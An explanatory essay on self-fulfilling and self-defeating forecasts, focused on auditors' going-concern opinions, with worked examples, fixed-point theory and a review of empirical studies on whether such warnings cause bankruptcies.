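# When AI risk assessments help cause the outcomes they predict

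## What it means for a forecast to help cause its outcome

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's published statement of substantial doubt that a firm will survive the coming year. Suppose a manufacturer that depends on bank loans receives one. The bank reads the opinion and declines to renew its loan, and the firm runs out of cash. A year later the auditor's doubt looks well founded, and it may have been, but the firm might have survived if the auditor had not published it.

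Publishing or using a risk assessment can change the chance of the outcome it predicts. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it. Automated systems now make such forecasts about loan defaults, crime and medical outcomes. Their developers usually judge them by accuracy, and a system can in principle become more accurate by making its forecasts more likely to come true.

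### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is an imaginary bank in 1932, solvent and well run, whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. Those who believe it queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms others, who join it, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton stipulates that the bank would have lasted for many years without the rumour. By contrast, astronomers' predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit.

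Merton required the belief to be false at the start, which is too narrow for auditing because a firm that receives a warning is often already in trouble. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drop this requirement. They count a prediction as self-fulfilling if the way people used it brought about the outcome, even if something else would have produced the same outcome later. In their comparison, a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire is still the cause even if lightning would soon have started another. A self-fulfilling forecast is therefore one that comes true at least partly because somebody made it.

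A self-defeating forecast makes itself false. Merton mentions this type in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy", and sets it aside. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that Covid-19 cases will rise. Policy makers respond with social distancing or vaccination, and the rise does not come. Anyone who compared the forecast with the case counts would mark it as an error, even though the warning helped prevent the rise.

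### Accuracy, influence and harm

Whether a forecast was accurate, whether it changed the outcome and whether the change did harm are separate questions. The Covid warning was inaccurate, influential and useful. Merton's rumour came true and ruined the depositors. A self-fulfilling forecast can also benefit people, as in a 1960s school experiment that King and Mertens retell. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked about a fifth of a school's pupils at random and told teachers that these pupils were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later, the chosen pupils had gained more in IQ than the rest, although later reviewers have cautioned against overstating the size of such effects.

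A medical model's accuracy can hide the harm it causes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients. It treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model separates short from long survivors even better than before.

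Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its ability to rank patients stays the same or improves after doctors start using it. This is a narrower, statistical use of the word, and it doesn't specify whether anyone was harmed. In their simplified setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, better ranking can accompany harm or benefit, depending on whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one and whether the predicted outcome is one that patients want.

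Influence is the hardest of the three to observe because it requires a comparison with the baseline risk, which is the chance of the outcome if no forecast is published. Nobody sees the same firm both with and without its warning. Ordinary checking does not solve this problem, since people look for mistakes when a prediction fails and, as King and Mertens point out, a self-fulfilling prophecy produces no error signal.

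### A worked firm

A small example makes the comparison exact. A firm depends on its lenders. If they withdraw, it fails with probability 0.9; if they stay, it fails with probability 0.1. An auditor publishes a probability of failure, p. (A real going-concern opinion is a warning without a number attached, but a number allows the arithmetic.) The lenders take the forecast at face value and withdraw with probability p. The risk after publication is therefore

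0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

If the auditor publishes nothing, the lenders withdraw with probability 0.25. The baseline risk is then 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.3.

If the auditor works out this baseline correctly and publishes 0.3, the lenders become a little more nervous and the risk rises to 0.34. Publishing 0.34 instead would raise it to 0.372. A forecast is a fixed point if it equals the chance of the outcome once that forecast has been published. Here that requires p = 0.1 + 0.8p, and the only solution is p = 0.5.

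| Published forecast | Risk after publication | Error in the forecast | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | n/a | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 too low | −0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 too low | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 too low | +0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 too high | +0.52 |

In the table, 0.25 is the only forecast that doesn't change the firm's risk of failure, and it is wrong. A forecast of 0.10 is also wrong, but it lowers that risk by calming the lenders. The only accurate forecast raises the risk by 20 percentage points. When the forecast is a going-concern opinion, the increase in the chance of bankruptcy that the opinion causes is called the inducement effect.

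If the auditor publishes a forecast of 0.5 for each of a hundred such firms, about fifty fail, whereas about thirty would have failed had the auditor stayed silent. The forecasts are still calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 0.5 happen half the time, so the record of those hundred firms shows no sign of a problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which outcomes behave as if they had been drawn from the forecaster's own probabilities. An observer could easily conclude that the forecaster is very good and has no influence on the outcomes.

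Data from before publication would reveal the forecast's effect, if anyone had them. The calibrated figure is 0.3 in those data and 0.5 afterwards, so no single number is calibrated for both periods. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result for medical models. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both on historical data and after doctors begin to use it has not changed patients' outcomes.

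### When a fixed point exists

The firm in the worked example has a fixed point, but for a long time it was unclear whether public forecasts of social events could be correct even in principle. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that they could not. In his view, people react to a published economic forecast and so make it false. If the forecaster corrects for the reaction, people react to the correction, and so on without end.

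In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon answered him in a paper on election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which is unpublished and affects nothing, from a public one, which people can react to. Here R(p) denotes the outcome when a forecaster publishes p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out the argument, a correct public forecast must exist if R is continuous, that is, if a small enough change in the forecast never produces a jump in the outcome.

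Simon's version can be drawn in a square with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The curve R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because R is continuous, it must meet the diagonal, and the meeting point is a fixed point. For the firm in the worked example, the line runs from 0.1 on the left to 0.9 on the right and crosses the diagonal at 0.5. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result when many quantities are forecast at once.

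The argument holds even if the forecaster's successive corrections never converge. Grunberg and Modigliani explained this in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) to a critic who had read their theorem as a claim about a converging series of forecasts. For the firm in the worked example, the corrections do converge, from 0.3 through 0.34 and 0.372 towards 0.5. But if people prevent an event in proportion to the warning, so that a forecast of p makes its chance 1 − p, corrections that start at 0.2 alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 for ever. Even then, 0.5 is a fixed point, and a forecaster who knows R can publish it straight away.

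R is hard to know. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that the forecaster would need to know every relationship in the system, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the example of the firm, if the lenders only half trusted the auditor and withdrew with a probability midway between 0.25 and p, the fixed point would drop from 0.5 to one third.

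There may also be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that there is exactly one if a change in the forecast always moves the risk by at most some fixed fraction of that change. For the firm in the worked example, the fraction is 0.8. They also construct a bank run, with a newspaper's AI system as the forecaster, in which the condition fails and the chance of a run matches the published forecast at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper would be right whether it printed 10 per cent or 90 per cent, so accuracy gives it no reason to prefer the forecast under which the bank probably survives. Oesterheld and colleagues call any forecast at a fixed point "self-fulfilling". "Fixed point" is the safer term, because a correct forecast of a comet's return is also a fixed point, even though it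 does not help cause the return.

Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified version of the Covid example in which policy makers impose distancing whenever the published probability of a large outbreak exceeds one half. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. A forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability 0, and a forecast of one half or less makes it 1, so any forecast they publish will be wrong.

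Researchers disagree about how often real reactions jump like this. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors think the assumption of continuous reactions misdescribes social life and conclude that the 1954 results rarely apply. Perdomo supports this concern with the example of school counsellors, who often decide which pupils get extra help by checking whether their predicted chance of success falls below a fixed cut-off. A thousand small lenders with different cut-offs would together respond fairly smoothly, but a single bank with one cut-off would produce a jump. In richer models, even smooth reactions may not be enough. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction can fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies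 on a very narrow class of data.

Randomising can restore calibration where no single forecast is correct. In Perdomo's example, the chance of the event is always 0.01 above the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise, so no fixed point exists. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between publishing 0.50 and 0.52 makes the true chance 0.51 either way, which equals the average forecast. The closer together the two forecasts are, the harder it is to detect the remaining error with any test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike. Perdomo proves that forecasters can find calibrated randomised rules efficiently from data, however abruptly people's reactions change with the forecast. Such rules settle Morgenstern's question about accuracy, but a forecaster can follow one and still push the outcome far from its baseline.

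### Scoring a forecast that has no influence

A proper scoring rule rewards accuracy by scoring each forecast against the outcome. Forecasters expect to score best by reporting their honest probabilities, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. A common rule rewards a low Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

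Take a weather forecaster who believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. If she announces 0.7, her loss will be 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Announcing 0.9 to sound decisive raises the expected loss to 0.25. So does hedging at 0.5. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecaster announces p, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

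An honest forecast makes the first term zero. The second term measures how uncertain the event is. It is largest at q = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain, and a weather forecaster cannot change it. The early theorists knew they were relying on this. Boeken and colleagues point to a 1956 paper in which John McCarthy lists, among his assumptions, that the forecaster cannot influence the predicted event. This assumption holds for rain but not for the firm in the worked example, where q is 0.1 + 0.8p, so the choice of forecast changes both terms.

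## How an auditor's warning can damage a firm, and how auditors respond

Geiger and Kumas (2018) point out in *Anticipation and Reaction to Going Concern Modified Audit Opinions by Sophisticated Investors* that, under professional standards, a going-concern opinion is not a prediction of failure. Investors and lenders still read it as a sign that the firm may fail. Some lenders state in the loan contract how they will respond to such an opinion, years before any warning appears.

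### Loan contracts and the price of credit

A covenant is a promise the borrower makes in a loan agreement. *A Lender's Guide To Going-Concern Qualifications* (Handler, Lee and Rubino, 2023) describes a common covenant that requires the borrower to deliver audited accounts, usually within 90 to 120 days, with an auditor's opinion that does not cast doubt on the firm's status as a going concern. An opinion that does cast doubt can put the borrower in default, which typically lets the lender demand the whole loan back at once. A firm that could have met its instalments for another year may be unable to repay it all immediately.

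Not every warning has this result, since many agreements exempt opinions that auditors issue only because a loan is about to mature or the firm may soon breach a financial covenant. According to Handler and colleagues, some borrowers also hold back their accounts while they try to obtain a clean opinion, and some change their financial year to postpone the deadline.

In *Audit Report Restrictions in Debt Covenants*, Menon and Williams (2016) studied firms with private debt and broadly confirmed their prediction that the clause is more common when the borrower's credit is weaker and the loan is longer. A going-concern opinion is therefore most likely to trigger a default at firms that are already financially weak.

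A firm that avoids default may still pay more for its next loan. *The information role of audit opinions in debt contracting* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2016) compared loans made in the year after a going-concern opinion with loans made in the year after a clean one. Interest spreads were 1.07 percentage points higher on average after a going-concern opinion, or $107,000 a year on a $10 million loan. For all modified opinions together, including those that only noted an accounting change, the average difference was 0.17 percentage points. Loans after modified opinions were also smaller and more often required collateral.

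Some of that difference would have existed without the opinion, because a firm that receives one has usually deteriorated, and lenders can see that in its accounts. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), the researchers did not claim that the opinions caused the worse terms. They did conclude that the opinions gave lenders private information, meaning what the auditor knows about a firm that outside researchers cannot observe. If so, publication did change the price of credit, but perhaps by correcting a price that had been too low, and a firm can fail because lenders have learned the truth about it. The 107 basis points also exclude the firms that suffered most, because a firm that no bank would lend to has no new loan to measure.

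### Ratings, investors and customers

Credit ratings offer weaker evidence. In *Going‐concern audit opinions for bankrupt companies*, Feldmann and Read (2013) studied US companies that filed for bankruptcy between 2000 and mid-2009, and found that Standard & Poor's tended to downgrade them after a going-concern opinion. A downgrade can raise borrowing costs further. But these companies were all close to bankruptcy, so many downgrades would probably have come anyway.

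Geiger and Kumas examined the daily trades of US institutional investors, such as fund managers, around a firm's first going-concern opinion. The institutions sold unusually heavily from about six months before the opinion until three months after it. The early sales cannot have been a reaction to the opinion itself, although some investors may have guessed that it was coming. After publication, institutions sold more when the auditor gave more reasons for doubt. This pattern did not appear before publication, which suggests that some of them were responding to the text.

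The opinion's effect on investors is hard to separate from that of other news, because most firms publish a new going-concern opinion at the same time as their annual earnings, which are usually terrible. *Measuring the market response to going concern modifications* (2018) concludes that earlier research therefore overstated how much investors learn from the opinion itself. Share sales hurt the firm mainly by lowering the share price, which makes it harder to raise money by issuing new shares. They do not take cash out of the firm.

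Customers may also leave, though ordinary shoppers seem to do so only once the firm is bankrupt. Antill and Hunter (2024), in *Consumer Choice and Corporate Bankruptcy*, ran an experiment while the car-rental company Hertz was in bankruptcy. Participants chose between a $50 Hertz gift card and cards of various values from its rival Enterprise, and a randomly chosen group first read that Hertz was bankrupt. Learning this reduced what they would pay for the Hertz card by 35 per cent. Across the paper's three experiments, the reduction ranged from 18 to 35 per cent.

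These effects are large, but they concern bankruptcy itself, not a warning of it. Antill and Hunter found that 48 per cent of participants knew that the retailer J.C. Penney had filed for bankruptcy. But when participants guessed which firms had come close to bankruptcy without ever filing, their guesses were unrelated to the firms' credit ratings. A paragraph in an audit report is unlikely to reach such customers. Business customers and suppliers have more reason to read one, because they may be waiting for goods or payment. Enomoto and Asano (2025), in *The Real Effects of Going Concern Information on Investment Decisions*, quote a *Financial Times* article warning that the reactions of these customers and suppliers can push a company into "a self-fulfilling crisis of cash and confidence".

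### How a warning can help

A default can also make a borrower negotiate with its lenders while it still has cash. Handler and colleagues note that a firm in trouble may have enough money to put off these talks, and that its owners may prefer to gamble on a risky strategy because the lenders would bear much of the loss. A going-concern opinion can force the talks to happen earlier. If the lenders then extend the loan and the firm sells a failing division, the warning may have prevented the bankruptcy, which would make it a self-defeating forecast.

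In the 1990s, weak Japanese banks lent distressed firms the money to pay interest on their existing loans. This hid the firms' trouble until many of them failed without warning. Since March 2003, Japan has required a listed company's managers to disclose substantial doubt about its survival in a note to the accounts and to produce a plan for dealing with the problem. The auditor assesses whether the plan is feasible.

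*Going Concern Notes, Downsizing, and Exit* (Saruyama and Xu, 2019) compares firms that published a going concern note with firms that showed recognised signs of distress, such as two consecutive annual losses, but published no note. The firms with notes cut their assets, debts and workforces more sharply, and afterwards generated more sales from each yen of assets. They also went bankrupt more often, and the survivors remained unprofitable for a long time.

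Managers publish a note when the firm is in danger, so the extra bankruptcies do not show that the notes did harm. The deeper cuts may also reflect more serious trouble, although Saruyama and Xu obtained similar results with methods that adjust for measured differences between firms. The rule requires a plan along with the warning, so the study cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the plan.

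Enomoto and Asano reached a less favourable conclusion about the system that replaced this one in 2009. Between 2010 and 2020, firms that disclosed going-concern doubts invested too little compared with other distressed firms. This was true even of firms that made only the milder disclosure, which is used when managers and auditors expect the firm's plan to work. Close ties to a bank reduced the problem, which fits the idea that outsiders' reactions to the disclosure restrict funding, since a bank that knows the firm well has less need to react. The two Japanese studies may partly describe the same behaviour. A firm that closes a factory could be restructuring usefully or underinvesting, depending on whether the factory was worth keeping, and knowing only that the firm shrank isn't enough to tell which.

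### What a wrong opinion costs the auditor

Auditors know about these consequences, and they have interests of their own. Investors may sue an auditor who gave no warning before a firm failed, and the auditor's reputation suffers, but a firm that survives after a warning may hire a different auditor. Geiger and Kumas cite evidence that clients often dismiss auditors over warnings that look unjustified, and that auditors who warned before a bankruptcy face less risk of litigation. A first going-concern opinion usually follows long negotiations with the firm's managers.

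The balance between the two costs determines how worried a self-interested auditor must be before warning. Let M be the cost of missing a failure, A the cost of a false alarm and q the chance that the firm fails. Staying silent has an expected cost of qM, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − q)A. Warning is cheaper when

q > A / (A + M).

If a false alarm costs the auditor $1.5 million and a missed failure costs $4 million, the threshold is 1.5/5.5, or about 0.27. If a change in the law halves the cost of a missed failure to $2 million, the threshold rises to 0.43, and the auditor stops warning firms with risks between 0.27 and 0.43. If a scandal instead raises that cost to $12 million, the threshold drops to 0.11. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so doubling both would not change the threshold.

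Two events in the United States changed the share of bankrupt firms whose auditors had warned beforehand. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 reduced auditors' exposure to lawsuits, and the share then fell from 59 per cent to 45 per cent. After the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, followed soon by its auditor, Arthur Andersen, the share rose from 40 per cent to 70 per cent.

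Both changes are in the direction expected from the threshold, and the second is very large, but neither was a controlled experiment. The kinds of firm that failed also changed over these years, and after Enron, auditors faced new regulation as well as angrier investors. The percentages also leave out firms that received a warning and survived, so a rise could come from better judgement or simply from more warnings. If an inducement effect exists, extra warnings would also raise the share by bankrupting some firms that would otherwise have survived, since each of those bankruptcies would have a prior warning.

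A client can discourage its auditor from issuing a going-concern opinion by threatening to leave. Research that the American Accounting Association publicised in 2019 found that most distressed US firms in a large sample had shopped around for a favourable auditor, and that doing so made a going-concern opinion less likely. National rules affect how believable the threat is. Belgian companies must engage an audit firm for three years at a time, so the threat is more believable in the third year, according to *Going-concern opinions, auditor switching, and the self-fulfilling prophecy effect*.

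### When the auditor expects the warning to do damage

The threshold formula treats q as fixed. If the warning itself raises q, then, perversely, an auditor who cared only about errors would warn more readily the more damage the warning did. Take a firm with a baseline risk of 0.3. If a warning has no effect on the firm, the auditor's expected false-alarm cost is 0.7 × $1.5 million, or $1.05 million. If the warning raises the risk to 0.5, that cost falls to $0.75 million, because the firm is less likely to survive and make the warning a false alarm.

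But a bankrupt client pays no more audit fees. Suppose the firm's future fees are worth $3 million to the auditor, and half of the clients that survive a warning change auditors, which accounts for the $1.5 million false-alarm cost. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are then:

| Auditor's choice | If the warning has no effect | If the warning raises the risk to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2.10 | 2.10 |
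| Warn | 1.95 | 2.25 |

If a warning does not make a client more likely to fail, the auditor loses a failing client's fees whether or not it warns. The fees then don't affect the choice, and warning costs the auditor less than staying silent. But if there is an inducement effect, meaning the warning itself can help cause the failure, warning puts the fees at risk and silence costs less. The auditor's response therefore depends on whether it shares in the damage a warning can do.

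*Strategic Auditor Behavior and Going-Concern Decisions* (1997) models a client that can try to avoid a going-concern opinion by switching auditors. In the model, the stronger the self-fulfilling effect, the less willing the auditor is to warn and the more willing the client is to switch. Clients also switch more readily when another auditor is likely to reach a different judgement, and auditors warn less often when their forecasts of the client's survival are less reliable.

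Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker (2003), in *Going-concern judgments*, had people play this game in a laboratory. The player in the auditor's role told the client the forecast and which opinion to expect, and the client could then keep the auditor or switch. The experimenters varied whether a going-concern opinion had a self-fulfilling effect and how accurate the forecasts were. When opinions had this effect, auditors issued fewer going-concern opinions and clients switched more often, particularly when forecasts were inaccurate. Contrary to one prediction, inaccurate forecasts did not make auditors give more clean opinions, though they did make clients switch more. Several players also followed fixed strategies that seemed to reflect a dislike of losses, a taste for risk or hostility to the other player more than the model's calculations.

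The experimenters controlled the self-fulfilling effect, so they could attribute the change in behaviour to it. But the players knew the effect was part of the game, whereas a practising auditor has to guess whether it exists and how strong it is.

That guess may influence the auditor before they deliberately decide which opinion to give. Guiral and colleagues (2011), in *To what extend is the going concern judgment influenced*, studied how auditors weigh good and bad news about a struggling firm. They used Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, in which people revise a belief after each piece of evidence. If S is the auditor's current belief that the firm will survive, good news of strength x raises S by β(1 − S)x and bad news of strength x lowers it by αSx, where β and α are the auditor's sensitivity to good and bad news.

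In an invented example, two auditors with different sensitivities start at S = 0.5 and receive one piece of good news and then one of bad news, each of strength 0.5. The first is equally sensitive to both, with α and β at 0.4, and ends at 0.48. The second has a β of 0.6 and an α of 0.2, and ends at about 0.59. The first now puts the chance of failure at 52 per cent and the second at 41 per cent, though they saw the same evidence and both may be sincere.

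The auditors who feared causing a failure gave more weight to favourable evidence and less to unfavourable evidence. Guiral and colleagues varied the order and wording of the evidence, but they measured the auditors' expectations of a self-fulfilling effect instead of assigning them. Auditors who expect warnings to do harm may differ in other ways, so the link between this fear and how they weighed the evidence is weaker evidence of cause than the auditor-client game provides. Experience may help, since Guiral, Rodgers and colleagues (2015), in *Can expertise mitigate auditors’ unintentional biases?*, found in a later experiment with European auditors that experience of this particular task reduced the fear of causing a failure.

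Outside the laboratory, Menon and Williams found that firms whose loan covenants forbid a going-concern opinion were more likely to receive one, and paid higher audit fees. An auditor afraid of doing damage should issue fewer of these warnings, because the clause makes them more dangerous to the firm. Firms with the clause tend to be weaker borrowers, which may fully explain the result. Auditors may also expect more trouble if they miss a failure when a lender has explicitly relied on their opinion, and charge for the risk. Fear of doing damage could still prevent some warnings at these firms, but other pressures on the auditor appear to outweigh it.

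## Whether going-concern opinions cause bankruptcies

An auditor who withholds a going-concern opinion for fear of bankrupting a client assumes that the opinion would make bankruptcy more likely. Firms that receive these opinions fail much more often than firms that don't. But auditors try to issue them to firms that are already in danger, so those firms would fail more often even if nobody read the opinions.

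The difference between the two groups therefore has two parts. Let W be the share of warned firms that fail and N the share of unwarned firms that fail. Let B be the baseline risk of the warned firms, the share that would have failed without a warning. Then

W − N = (W − B) + (B − N).

The first bracket is the inducement effect, and the second arises because auditors choose riskier firms to warn. Researchers can count W and N, but nobody observes B. The same figures are therefore compatible with a large inducement effect, no effect, or warnings that save firms. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind will not solve it.

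Suppose a thousand firms have identical accounts, but a hundred of them have just lost their main customer and have told only their auditors. Each of those hundred has a 40 per cent chance of failing, and each of the other nine hundred has a 2 per cent chance. The auditors issue going-concern opinions for 80 of the hundred and 45 of the rest, and these warnings have no effect on anyone. About 33 of the 125 warned firms fail, or 26 per cent, as do about 25 of the other 875, or 3 per cent. A researcher who could compare the firms only by their accounts would find that warned firms failed about nine times as often as seemingly identical firms that were not warned.

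In the United States, between 80 and 90 per cent of firms that receive a going-concern opinion do not file for bankruptcy within the following year. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* (2020) covers 2,921 firms that received a first going-concern opinion between 1999 and 2015, of which 16.8 per cent entered bankruptcy within a year. The opinions therefore cannot have caused bankruptcy within the year at more than about 17 per cent of these firms.

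The limit is consistent with going-concern opinions either causing or preventing bankruptcies. If 10 in 100 firms would have failed without the opinions, the opinions caused about 7 bankruptcies, but if 20 would have failed, they prevented about 3. A high survival rate also doesn't mean that the auditors were wrong, since a firm can be in real danger and still survive.

### Comparing warned firms with similar firms

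Researchers usually try to estimate the effect of a going-concern opinion on a firm's chance of failure by matching. They pair each warned firm with an unwarned one that looks equally distressed in its accounts, then compare how many of each fail. Gleason, Nagle and colleagues (2022), in *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy*, did this for US firms. Frey (2014) did it for listed German companies, partly with propensity scores, which estimate from a firm's accounts how likely it was to receive a warning. Taffler and Citron (2001), in *Ethical Behaviour in the UK Audit Profession*, studied British firms. Carey and colleagues (2008) compared Australian companies that had received their first going-concern opinion with distressed companies that had received clean opinions.

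There are also two Belgian studies from 2003. One is Vanstraelen's *Going-concern opinions, auditor switching, and the self-fulfilling prophecy effect*. In the other, Gaeremynck and Willekens studied private companies and allowed for influence in both directions between the audit report and the closure of the business.

| Country | Study | Did warned firms fail more often than similar firms? |
|---|---|---|
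| United States | Gleason and colleagues | Yes |
| Germany | Frey | Yes, except during the global financial crisis |
| Belgium | Vanstraelen; Gaeremynck and Willekens | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Taffler and Citron | No clear difference |
| Australia | Carey and colleagues | No clear difference |

Matching firms on their accounts cannot rule out that auditors acted on private information. The unwarned firm in each pair also had an auditor, who looked at similar accounts and decided that no warning was needed. That auditor may have known that the firm's parent company had promised it money or that its bank had agreed to extend a loan, and these facts may not appear in the figures researchers use for matching. Close matching can even make the problem more prominent, because when two firms have the same accounts, the most obvious remaining explanation for why only one was warned is something an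 auditor knew and the researcher did not.

The British and Australian results are harder to interpret than they look because auditors may have useful private information. If they do, warned firms should fail more often than matched firms that got no warning, even if the warnings have no effect. Finding no difference could mean that the auditors knew little beyond the accounts and their warnings had no effect, or that the warnings prevented enough failures to offset the auditors' skill in picking weak firms.

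Or the samples may have been too small. Suppose a study has 50 matched pairs, and warnings double the chance of failure from 10 to 20 per cent. The researchers would expect five failures in one group and ten in the other, a difference that often arises by chance. By the usual statistical standard, such a study would detect the doubling only about three times in ten. The studies also differ in their samples, periods and definitions of failure. Frey, for example, counted any termination of the business, not just bankruptcy. A handful of such studies is therefore weak evidence that warnings are more dangerous in Belgium than in Britain.

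Evidence from Japan shows most clearly how private information can be mistaken for a causal effect. Saruyama and Xu found that 31 of 446 firms with a first going-concern note, or 7 per cent, went bankrupt within a year. After adjusting for differences in accounts, share prices and ownership, they estimated that these firms' average chance of bankruptcy was 5.9 percentage points higher with the note than without it. If that whole difference were causal, the notes would be responsible for about 26 of the 31 bankruptcies, and firms with two years of losses, depleted capital and managers who openly doubted their survival would otherwise have had a risk close to zero.

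That is hard to believe. Saruyama and Xu used a "doubly robust" method, which combines a model of which firms publish a note with a model of which firms go bankrupt. The estimate is sound if either model is right, but the method cannot adjust for relevant facts that nobody recorded about a firm. Saruyama and Xu treat the 5.9 points mainly as confirmation that the notes predict bankruptcy, which is a safer reading.

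Crises might show whether warnings do more damage when lenders are nervous. Gleason and colleagues found that the link between warnings and bankruptcy grew stronger around 2002, when accounting scandals led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened US rules on auditing and company accounts. The link did not grow stronger in the financial crisis of 2007–08, and Frey's German result disappeared in that crisis. Perhaps warnings made little difference then because banks were already refusing credit to weak firms, whether or not an auditor had warned about them.

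But a crisis also changes which firms auditors warn. If the scandals made auditors look harder for trouble and find more of it, warned firms would fail more often relative to their matches even if the effect of a warning stayed the same. If frightened auditors instead began to warn almost every weak client, the link between warnings and bankruptcy would weaken. Gleason and colleagues' comparison cannot separate these changes from a change in how lenders reacted.

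All these studies also count failures within a limited period, usually a year. If a lender reads the opinion and calls in its loan, a firm that would have gone bankrupt after eighteen months may do so after six. It then counts as an extra bankruptcy, although the opinion only brought the failure forward by a year and did not bankrupt a firm that would have recovered. That year may still matter a great deal to employees and suppliers.

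### Assuming an amount of private information

Going-concern opinions may precede bankruptcies because they predict them or because they induce them. Later accounting research has cited *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions* (Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) as evidence that the opinions speed up bankruptcy. Several of the researchers behind that paper then worked on a more cautious analysis, *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (Papakostas and colleagues, 2021). Its sensitivity analysis assumes that auditors have a certain amount of private information, calculates the inducement effect that would follow, and repeats the calculation for other amounts, without trying to measure what auditors privately know.

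The data cover 20,773 firm-years, where a firm-year is one firm observed for one year. Auditors issued 1,535 going-concern opinions, and there were 522 bankruptcies, of which 282 followed a warning. The raw rates are

282 / 1,535 = 18.4 per cent with a warning, and

240 / 19,238 = 1.2 per cent without one.

Warned firms therefore went bankrupt 14.7 times as often. Papakostas and colleagues also report a much higher figure, 52.68, which is an average of the ratios for individual firms. Firms with almost no risk can dominate such an average even though they account for few bankruptcies. For example, if a warning goes with a rise in one hypothetical firm's risk from 0.01 to 2 per cent and in another's from 10 to 30 per cent, the ratios are 200 and 3. Their average is about 100, but the average risk rises only from about 5 to 16 per cent, a ratio of 3.2.

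Neither 14.7 nor 52.68 is an estimate of what warnings cause. To get one, Papakostas and colleagues add a hidden quantity, u, for the private information. It is positive when the auditor knows of bad news that is missing from the recorded data, negative for good news, and zero on average. With x standing for everything that researchers can observe about the firm, the model is

chance of a warning = Φ(g(x) + u),

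chance of bankruptcy without a warning = Φ(b₀(x) + u),

chance of bankruptcy with a warning = Φ(b₁(x) + u).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a score of −1.645 gives 5 per cent. The functions g, b₀ and b₁ convert the firm's observable features into scores. Because u appears in all three lines, bad news makes the auditor more likely to warn and the firm more likely to fail. The inducement effect is the third line minus the second, with the firm's x and u held fixed.

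The important assumption is the standard deviation of u. When it is small, auditors know little beyond the recorded data. As it grows, they more often know something important, and warned firms are increasingly those with bad hidden news. If a firm whose observable features give it a 7 per cent chance of a warning does receive one, its expected u is only 0.02 when the standard deviation is 0.1, but about 1.4 when it is 1. Assuming a larger standard deviation therefore attributes more of the extra bankruptcies to hidden news and less to the warning.

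For firms with given observable features, Papakostas and colleagues estimate three quantities from the data: the share that receive warnings, the share of warned firms that go bankrupt, and the share of unwarned firms that do. They use Bayesian additive regression trees, a machine-learning method that adds together many small decision trees, so they don't have to assume, for example, that risk rises in a straight line with debt. They then choose a spread and solve for the three unknown scores.

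| Assumed spread of u | Risk of a "5 per cent" firm with typical bad news | Estimated risk ratio | Estimated risk difference | Bankruptcies caused per 1,535 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 111 | 0.100 | 154 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 33.9 | 0.041 | 63 |
| 1 | 26% | 4.08 | 0.007 | 11 |

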